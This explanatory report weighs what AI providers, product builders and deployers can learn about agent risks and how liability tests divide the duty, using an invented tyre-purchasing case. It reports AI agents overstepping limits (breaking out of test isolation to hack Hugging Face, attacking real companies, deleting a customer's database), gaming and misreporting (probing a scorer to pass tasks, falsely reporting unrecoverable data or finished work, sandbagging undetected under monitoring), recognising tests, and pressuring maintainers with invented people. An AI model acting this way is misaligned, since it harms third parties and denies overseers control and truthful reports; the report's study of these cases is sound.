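Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the study, reports that the best score in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

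Li and colleagues found two weaknesses in the earlier design. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions for how well they worked on GPT-4.1, so other models may have seemed less aware than they were. The transcripts of real use also came from a mixture of models. Models from every company rated Claude's transcripts more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models, and the producing model accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. After adjusting for both problems, Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

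A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found little effect. Sheshadri and colleagues looked for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model complies depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. Only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%. Knecht and colleagues found that models which mentioned being tested behaved much the same anyway. These findings are reassuring about tests for common failures. But a gap of less than 1% could still hide a failure rate like Astra's 0.17%, so the findings are little help in judging the rare behaviour that customers have most trouble finding.

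Evaluators still treat evaluation awareness as an open problem. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Partly for that reason, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned testing too often. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know whether it would attack a target it believed was real.

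Realistic tests are possible for ordinary tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, giving each one chances to sabotage safety research. The simulation closely copied the tools and prompts of a real coding product. On everyday coding tasks, the models could hardly tell it from logs of AISI's own staff at work, and the best reached 62% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. They could tell the difference much better on the sabotage tasks, mainly because the situations were unusually sensitive. Human reviewers confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

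Dunmore's task is an everyday one, which helps. Running out of tyres is an ordinary event for a logistics firm, so a trial of it looks much more like real work than a test of whether a model will sabotage research does. Tarbox could also check whether the model can tell its trials from real work, because Li and colleagues' method needs no access to the weights. Tarbox would show the model transcripts of its mock weekends and of real purchases, and ask which were tests. A dummy card or a seller that never delivers might still reveal that a purchase was a test.

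### What the customer can't inspect

A provider can read everything the model writes while reasoning and study the numerical activity inside it. Several research groups have altered the internal signals linked to test awareness and found that safety-related behaviour also changed. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can't try this. Dunmore sees orders, emails and the agent's own summaries.

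Specialist testers often see less than the provider too, and a deployer such as a freight firm in Rotterdam is unlikely to get more access than they do. AISI had access to the full reasoning of the Claude models it tested but not to that of GPT-5. Souly and colleagues recorded no instances of GPT-5 mentioning testing, but they caution that they had less visibility into that model. Apollo compared Astra's test awareness with that of GPT-5.5 because it couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

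Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of risks fails to reach the business that uses an AI product. Suppliers keep information to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only in use. Duties to pass information down the chain, such as those in the EU AI Act, can directly fix only the first problem. The thirty tyre orders came from a combination of parts, and neither Lindqvist nor Tarbox knew the whole problem.

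### How much better the provider knows

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that providers can know things their customers can't. The company had planned an October 2026 launch, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, but it could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools even when that was unsafe.

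These failings are serious in a purchasing agent, which might buy from an unlisted seller and then report that it had kept to the list. OpenAI found them before any customer had the new model, by comparing it with the previous one, whereas Dunmore would have had to find them in its own accounts. Jain also said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles, and Dunmore's weekend without tyres is that kind of obstacle.

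The case also shows how limited a provider's knowledge can be. OpenAI knew that the model had become worse but still has to investigate why. Outsiders know even less. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not say which ones, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI's threshold was strict or lenient.

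Providers also have far more material to test on. To test the released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. It had Astra and Sol each replace the final turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model graded the results for severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one in 740. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. A 300-task trial would be very unlikely to reveal the difference between the two models' rates.

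OpenAI warns that the results are a better guide to its own internal use than to its customers' use. The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. A judge choosing between a simulated continuation and the original picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

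Much of the provider's advantage depends on reading the model's reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable way to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall, but expects that a few more declines like this would greatly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be due to Astra revealing less in its reasoning, although OpenAI's evaluations indicate that monitors can catch highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning.

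Anthropic also learned some important things about Claude Mythos Preview only after testing it. The company acknowledged that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged during monitored internal use, according to Verma and Tkeshelashvili's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Anthropic had added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but found it hard to test long tasks on a network in that time. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should rely mainly on staged release and live monitoring, though testing beforehand is still necessary.

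The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, writing that even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned. If verification means proof, this is hard to dispute. Souly and colleagues accept that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of not being caught, and a provider's tests have the same weakness. In this sense of verification, the argument that deployers can't verify a model's propensities applies equally to providers, so it does little to distinguish the two.

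But companies make most decisions about models without proof. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it had measured a decline, which is much easier than showing that a model is safe. Weil also points out that the developer holds the relevant evidence. A provider can estimate rates, compare versions and look for causes, while a customer can only roughly estimate rates and compare versions, and can hardly look for causes at all.

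### What system cards and outside evaluators offer

Providers publish part of what they know in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. California also requires transparency reports from large developers. In the Astra card, the figures most relevant to Dunmore's concerns come from simulated office tasks that OpenAI made tricky with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user.

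| Rate of unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Adding the policy to the older model helped almost as much as replacing it with the newer one. Tarbox can use that when it chooses a model and writes its instructions. But Dunmore can't work out its own failure rate from the table, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks and Dunmore's everyday purchases are mostly easy. The card also can't cover Tarbox's code, the forty suppliers or a dishonest seller who finds the agent's email address.

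System cards also change after publication, so a customer who reads one only at launch can miss warnings and corrections. OpenAI released Astra's system card on 3 September 2026. On 9 September it added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

Outside evaluators are useful because they choose what to test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, a finding any provider would have been reluctant to announce. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in later AISI tests, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested less. AISI ran these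 exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so a customer would get a different combination of model and filters.

The evaluators have little time, however. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning for only two of them. Evaluators also concentrate on severe risks such as hacking and sabotage, so Dunmore is unlikely to find an independent test of whether a model keeps to a list of tyre suppliers. It can still learn which weaknesses to look for. If a model's card shows that it sometimes misreports its work, for example, Dunmore has good reason to check the agent's summaries against the bank statement.

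### What only the deployer can learn

Dunmore has a record of real purchases and knows which ones it wanted, which Lindqvist and the evaluators do not. Real use avoids the main weaknesses of a trial, because the sellers are real and the model has no test to recognise. If Dunmore checked 18,250 purchases in a year and found no broken rules, the upper bound on the failure rate for that mix of work would be about 0.016%.

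The mix can be misleading, though. Suppose all the approved suppliers were out of tyres at once on only three weekends that year, and the agent behaved well each time. Dunmore then has three clean trials of that situation rather than 18,250. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials, but the full formula gives an upper bound of 63%. Dunmore can therefore learn almost nothing about a shortage from a long, clean record of routine orders. The 300 mock weekends are artificial, but they are a better guide to shortages because they concentrate on them. Dunmore could use its logs to find such rare situations and ask Tarbox to build trials around them.

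The records are useful only if someone compares them with what should have happened. The agent's summary might list only approved suppliers, while the card statement shows a payment to an unfamiliar name. Dunmore has both, so it can spot the conflict within minutes.

Tarbox could learn more than any single customer by combining its customers' results. If 100 customers each ran 300 trials without a failure on the same version of the product, the combined 30,000 trials would lower the bound on the failure rate from 1% to 0.01%. The 0.01% bound would apply only to the situations they tested, and only if their settings were similar enough to count as the same trial. A few customers could still have failures far more often than average, as with the careless 10% in the earlier calculation.

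## Tests for deciding who should carry a duty

Dunmore knows which purchases it wanted, but Lindqvist knows far more about the model that did the buying. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding who should carry a duty when knowledge and power lie with different people. Some tests depend on who could have prevented the harm, and others on who gains from the activity or can afford to pay, so people who apply different tests to the same event can blame different companies.

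### Knowledge and control together

According to Reed and colleagues, the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor argue that it makes sense to hold an organisation accountable only if it has both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. This is fair, because nobody carries a duty they couldn't have met. But a strict reading may leave nobody with a duty. Lindqvist may know that its model sometimes ignores written rules but doesn't control Dunmore's card, while Dunmore controls the card but may not know how the model behaves. Reed and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks people can't foresee many, perhaps most, AI errors unless they can see or explain how the AI works.

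Fraser and Suzor respond by changing what people have to foresee. In *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), they draw on system safety, an engineering approach that looks for the causes of accidents in a whole system rather than in one broken part. They treat a hazard as a set of social and technical conditions, including what a system can reach, where people use it and how the organisations around it work. In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser gives the example of companion chatbots. Companies made them available to children and in some cases marketed them to people with mental health problems, and users could choose cruel or possessive personalities. The danger of that arrangement was easy to see, even though nobody could have predicted a particular harmful message.

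In the same way, nobody could have predicted thirty orders of €4,900, but Tarbox knew that its code didn't check sellers, and Dunmore had given a card with a €200,000 limit to an agent with an open browser. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, in the Journal of Tort Law, argues similarly against developers who might call a harm unforeseeable because the exact chain of causes was new or obscure.

This broad view of hazards makes foreseeability less useful for choosing between companies. Lindqvist could foresee that some customer would give an agent too much access. Described that broadly, every company could foresee the loss, and only control distinguishes them. But companies can give up control. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses the control test to explain why the Act relaxes some duties for providers that publish their weights, since they can no longer direct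 how others use the model. Those providers did, however, control the decision to publish.

### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

Economists who study law start from cost. Under a well-known test that the American judge Learned Hand stated in 1947, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A court has to make that comparison itself, after the event. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed that courts instead ask which party was best placed to compare the costs beforehand and act on the result. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", would bear the loss and so have a reason to find the right precaution. This approach would suit AI regulators, who seldom know how much testing is enough.

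The company best placed to compare costs may not be able to act on the comparison. Lindqvist could estimate how often its model ignores a written rule and what better training would cost, but it couldn't add a seller check to Tarbox's code.

*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a more general objection from the economist Mario Rizzo, who argued that courts can't identify the cheaper cost avoider in a changing world because nobody has the information. AI models change quickly enough to illustrate his point. In OpenAI's tests, its written confirmation policy prevented far more unauthorised transactions with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-6 Astra, so a page of instructions from a company like Tarbox would have been much more effective with the older model. Rizzo preferred to make whoever caused the harm pay, however reasonably they had behaved. Courts would no longer have to compare precautions,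 but when three companies had contributed to a harm, they would still have to decide who caused it.

### Care by one side or by both

Steven Shavell, another economist, distinguishes accidents that only one party's care can affect from those that depend on the care of both. In his paper *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the second party is the victim. Dunmore is the victim of the tyre orders, but it would be a second possible wrongdoer if its agent harmed an outsider. The costs of care add up the same way whether the second party is a victim or a wrongdoer.

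Suppose, as an invented example, that care by the provider costs 2 and removes 60% of the expected harm, and care by the deployer costs 3 and removes 50% of what remains. H is the expected harm when nobody takes care, and the total cost is the cost of care plus the remaining expected harm.

| Who takes care | Total cost | When H = 10 | When H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H | 10 | 20 |
| Provider alone | 2 + 0.4H | 6 | 10 |
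| Deployer alone | 3 + 0.5H | 8 | 13 |
| Both | 5 + 0.2H | 7 | 9 |

When the expected harm is 10, care by the provider alone is cheapest, and when it is 20, care by both is cheapest. Adding the deployer's care pays when

5 + 0.2H < 2 + 0.4H, so 3 < 0.2H, so H > 15.

This supports asking more of deployers in high-stakes settings. A hospital with an expected harm of 20 should add its own precautions to the provider's, while a warehouse with an expected harm of 10 could reasonably rely on the provider. But if the provider has taken no care, the warehouse's precautions would reduce expected harm by 5 at a cost of 3. Whether Dunmore is careless under Hand's test therefore depends on what Lindqvist did, most of which Dunmore can't see.

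The provider's care also costs less per customer than the table shows if one round of training protects many customers. Suppose ten deployers each face an expected harm of 1. Training that costs 2 in total would reduce their combined expected harm from 10 to 4, but no deployer would gain by spending 3 on its own precautions.

Companies won't necessarily choose the arrangement with the lowest total cost, because they don't bear all the harm. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, modelled AI agents that operate inside a user's online accounts. In their model, the agent's supplier invests too little in safety when some of the harm falls on platforms or third parties, because it captures only part of the value of reducing risk. In the invented example, if H is 10 and Lindqvist bears a fifth of the harm, taking care saves it 1.2 but costs it 2. Taking care pays off for Lindqvist only if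 it bears more than a third of the harm.

Shavell also points out that people choose how much to do something as well as how carefully to do it. Someone who owes only reasonable care will keep doing more until it brings them no further benefit, ignoring the losses from accidents that still happen. Dunmore could meet every standard of care and still let its agent place orders worth ten cents to the firm, even if each one caused an expected loss of 50 cents to other people. For simplicity, Shavell assumes that courts can easily tell whether a party took due care. In the tyre case, though, a court would need logs from three companies to decide this.

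### What the arithmetic omits

The calculation assumes that someone knows the expected harm. Suppose a failure would cost 2,500. The expected harm is 20 if the probability of failure is 0.8%, and 10 if it is 0.4%. The threshold of 15 lies between these figures, but 300 trials without a failure wouldn't rule out either probability. Dunmore would have to decide on its precautions without knowing whether they were worth the cost.

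An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million both give an expected harm of 10. A company might be able to pay compensation for the smaller loss, but the larger one could bankrupt it, and no payment can reverse deaths or a permanent loss of control. For harms like these, it is reasonable to want more care than the table recommends.

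The 50% figure for the deployer's care assumes that its safeguards work well on the failures that get past the provider. If both sets of safeguards tend to miss the same cases, the deployer might remove only 25% of the remaining harm. With H at 20, the provider's care leaves 8 and the deployer's care reduces that to 6. The total is then 11 with both and 10 with the provider's care alone, so adding the deployer's care no longer lowers the total.

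### Benefit and ability to pay

Some tests have little to do with prevention. Teichmann's four principles for allocating duties are control, foreseeability, capability and benefit. He compares the benefit principle to the rule that polluters should pay for their pollution. If a bank saves money by automating credit scoring, it should spend some of the savings on oversight. He also warns that if only providers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly because they would reason that the provider had already certified the system.

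All three companies profit, so benefit is a good argument against exempting any of them but a poor way to choose between them. Dunmore probably gains most from its own agent, which saves a buyer's time, while Lindqvist may earn very little from each order. Across all the products built on the model, though, Lindqvist could easily gain more than any single customer, so the answer depends on whether one looks at a single deployment or the whole market.

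Teichmann's notion of capability covers expertise, money and technical access. A small firm that fine-tunes a model might reasonably have to document its limits and test its own narrow use, while the original provider makes the fundamental improvements. This test partly overlaps with the control test, but a company can afford to pay for a harm without having been able to prevent it. Lindqvist's money, for example, wouldn't have helped it see the missing check in Tarbox's code.

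Ability to pay still affects how careful companies are. If Tarbox has assets of €2 million and its product could cause €1 billion of damage, it can lose at most 0.2% of that amount, so liability gives it little reason to prevent a disaster. Holding the richest company liable would make compensation more likely, but it could leave the others with less reason to take care.

### The problem of many hands

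The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to computing and identified three more barriers to accountability: bugs, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it.

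All four could arise over the weekend's tyre orders. Tarbox could say every model makes mistakes, Dunmore could say the agent did it, and Lindqvist could point to terms that disclaim liability. Each company could also truthfully say the others contributed.

Buying AI as a service makes it harder to decide who should carry a duty. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain*, a law firm's summary of research, explains that data now passes between many companies, whereas previously the program did. Dunmore's stock records go to Tarbox and then to Lindqvist, and come back as an order that goes on to a seller. Each company controls only its own service. Reed and colleagues call the result "accountability fragmentation", citing Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, who study accountability in these supply chains. Beatriz Botero Arcila adds, in work for Mozilla covered by the Berkman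 Klein Center's *AI liability along value chain* (2025), that several mistakes often combine to cause an accident, and that opaque systems make them difficult to find.

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners. They consistently acknowledged harms but thought someone else should deal with them, almost always someone outside their own team.

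The many-hands problem is a reason for a lawmaker to assign the duty before anything goes wrong, because if each company expects another to check the sellers, nobody will. It doesn't help the lawmaker choose between Lindqvist, Tarbox and Dunmore. Mozilla (2025) summarises Botero Arcila's proposal, in which companies along the chain share responsibility if someone can show they were at fault, and claimants get help with evidence and the burden of proof. This helps a victim who can't tell whose mistake caused the harm, but the companies still wouldn't know in advance which of them should check the sellers.

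### The Ada Lovelace Institute's principles

Brown offers regulators four principles for assigning duties in AI supply chains: transparency, incentivisation, efficacy and accountability through contracts. Transparency requires companies to share information in both directions, so that Tarbox learns about the model's limits and Lindqvist hears about failures. Brown also cites research that recommends saving a copy of a system's state when harm occurs, so that investigators can examine the version responsible. He warns that companies may not act on the information they have, so regulators also need to create incentives.

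Efficacy is about who can most easily identify a risk and who is best placed to reduce it. When a customer uses a model through a limited interface, Brown says a regulator could give the developer primary responsibility, because the developer can monitor use and only it can change the model. He also cites an open letter from European civil society groups, which argued that moving all the obligations downstream "would make these systems less safe", but the groups thought deploying companies were best placed to provide human oversight and testing for a particular use.

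Brown's historical precedent is *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case about a car with a faulty wheel that Buick had bought from another manufacturer. The court held that Buick had a duty to test the components because neither the dealer nor the buyer knew much about how the car was made. In the Dunmore case, Tarbox is like Buick because it builds a product from a part that someone else made. But the court had in mind "ordinary and simple tests", which can't reveal a rare tendency in a model. The precedent better supports requiring Tarbox to check its own code than holding it responsible for everything the model does.

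Contracts can allocate the remaining work, for instance by requiring a developer to fix errors that a deployer reports. However, Brown notes that suppliers are often larger than their customers, who may have little power to negotiate. Dunmore has no contract with Lindqvist.

Brown's principles are more useful as a checklist for regulators than as a way to settle a dispute. He doesn't say which should take priority when, for example, the company best able to reduce a risk is outside the regulator's jurisdiction. A Dutch regulator could more easily put pressure on Dunmore in Rotterdam than on Lindqvist in California, even if the problem was in the model.

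### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Who should carry the duty for the tyre orders | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and control together | Tarbox, and to some extent Dunmore | Tarbox knew its code and could change it; Dunmore could limit the card |
| Cheapest cost avoider | Tarbox | One check against a list of forty suppliers would have stopped every order |
| Care by both sides | Tarbox and Dunmore, perhaps Lindqvist | Depends on how much harm remains after the cheapest precaution |
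| Benefit | Dunmore for its own agent, all three across the market | Everyone profits from the agent's work |
| Ability to pay | Probably Lindqvist | It is likely to have the most money |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's efficacy principle | Tarbox for the product, Lindqvist for the model | Each can correct its own part |

The first two tests both assign the duty to Tarbox, because the missing check would have cost little to add and belonged in Tarbox's own code. Benefit and ability to pay are better suited to deciding who should compensate a victim, since making Lindqvist pay for the tyres would not add a seller check to Tarbox's product. Using them to assign the duty of prevention could give the work to a company that can't do it.

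The prevention tests can also conflict. Suppose the agent buys from an unlisted seller and then reports that it kept to the list. Lindqvist is best placed to learn how often the model misreports its work and to train it not to, so the knowledge and control test favours giving Lindqvist the duty. But Dunmore could catch the false report from its card statement, which makes Dunmore the cheapest avoider of any further losses. The two duties are compatible, and if the law imposed only Dunmore's, every other customer would have to catch the same kind of false report itself.

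## Which party could have prevented the incidents of 2026

Most of the tests give the same answer for the tyre orders, partly because the example is invented and has no missing facts. Some facts about the real incidents of 2026 are missing, but the organisations involved have published enough to show which safeguards failed and who could have supplied them. In most cases a developer was testing its own model's hacking ability, so one company held several of the roles that are split among Lindqvist, Tarbox and Dunmore.

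### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

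Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their task. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve.

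OpenAI trained the models, set up the tests, ran them and hosted them. It also had several chances to intervene:

- On 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using internet access they weren't allowed to have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking tests and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, another alert led staff to a serious compromise of an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet the next day.

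Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says, more gently, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the breach, which came from tests that began in July. But OpenAI could have kept the tests suspended until someone had explained the agents' behaviour, and a delay would have done it little harm compared with what followed. The staff who saw the alerts had part of the explanation, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were.

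OpenAI could also have changed the tests. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing parts of a system they weren't meant to use, and that this probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. So OpenAI failed both as a provider, in training, and as a deployer, in monitoring and isolation.

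The agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, and passwords that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online. Better security at Hugging Face would have limited the damage, but Hugging Face couldn't know that the tests were taking place. It noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later.

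OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already had this kind of monitoring in July, but used it mainly on its staff's coding work rather than on research tests. The claim about the current system is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover the claims in OpenAI's report.

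### Four developers and one contractor

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of outside organisations, three in all. The earliest incidents dated from April. All six runs involved a test environment that belonged to Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests models for several developers.

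The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

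Anthropic lists several safeguards that might have prevented this. The two companies could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them, and read the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic wrote the instructions, and clearer ones about which systems were in scope might also have been enough. Neither company noticed the open connection until late July. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

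Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That reasonably describes how each incident began, but not everything that happened next. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. Still, the models behaved differently with the same open connection, and only Anthropic could influence how they behaved.

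Other developers had the same problem with Irregular. OpenAI announced on 4 August that Irregular had uncovered a case involving OpenAI's models (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Mann, citing unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026), OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular, and Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case involved the same problem as Anthropic's.

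Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company in the security exercise had the same name as a real one. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company.

Irregular stressed that none of the incidents was a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The incidents therefore seem less alarming as evidence of what the models can do, but the missing safeguard seems more basic. Irregular was probably the cheapest cost avoider, since one check of its own environment would have protected four customers. The developers could have made the same check, and they had better reason to worry about what their models might do with a connection.

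An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations. This is Thompson's problem of many hands in a chain of only two companies. The incidents are also an example of safeguards failing together, because one mistake at Irregular affected four leading developers at once.

### A government tester as deployer

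AISI runs models it didn't build, which makes it more like Dunmore than the developers are. In July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

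AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as trusted testers are allowed to do, and had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the exercise. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models became more capable.

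In some runs, the prompt also contained an error that made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, though agents broke the rules in runs without the error too. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because AISI hadn't thought it clearly necessary for models with alignment training. AISI, the deployer, relied on the provider's training to cover something missing from its own instructions, as Tarbox and Dunmore did with the supplier list. A more explicit instruction might have helped, as it did in AISI's exercises with GPT-6 Astra, although the models were different.

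The choice of model also made a difference:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is less certain than these shares suggest. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. But AISI ran both models in the same exercise, and most of the trouble came from one of them. AISI could have prevented all of it by restricting the network, while Anthropic could perhaps have made it rarer through training.

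### Agents that customers run

Few of the published accounts concern an ordinary customer. One of the best documented is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was paying to use Replit's agent, which writes software from instructions in plain English. He told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand companies and executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

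Lemkin, the deployer, had only an instruction as a safeguard, because the product had no setting to enforce a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes. Replit could have supplied the safeguard beforehand, and every customer would have had it. A more obedient model would also have helped, but the separation works even when the model disobeys. Lemkin could have kept valuable data off a new product, which is sensible advice but hard to follow for a customer paying for a tool to build working software.

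Anthropic (2026) describes how an agent using OpenClaw, a free program for running autonomous agents, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Whoever ran the agent could have required it to get approval before publishing anything. OpenClaw's developers could have made approval the default, but a user who wanted an unsupervised agent might have switched that setting off.

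In *Agents of Chaos*, a study published in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat service, files, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some normally and some trying to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases in which agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed private information, carried out destructive commands or reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

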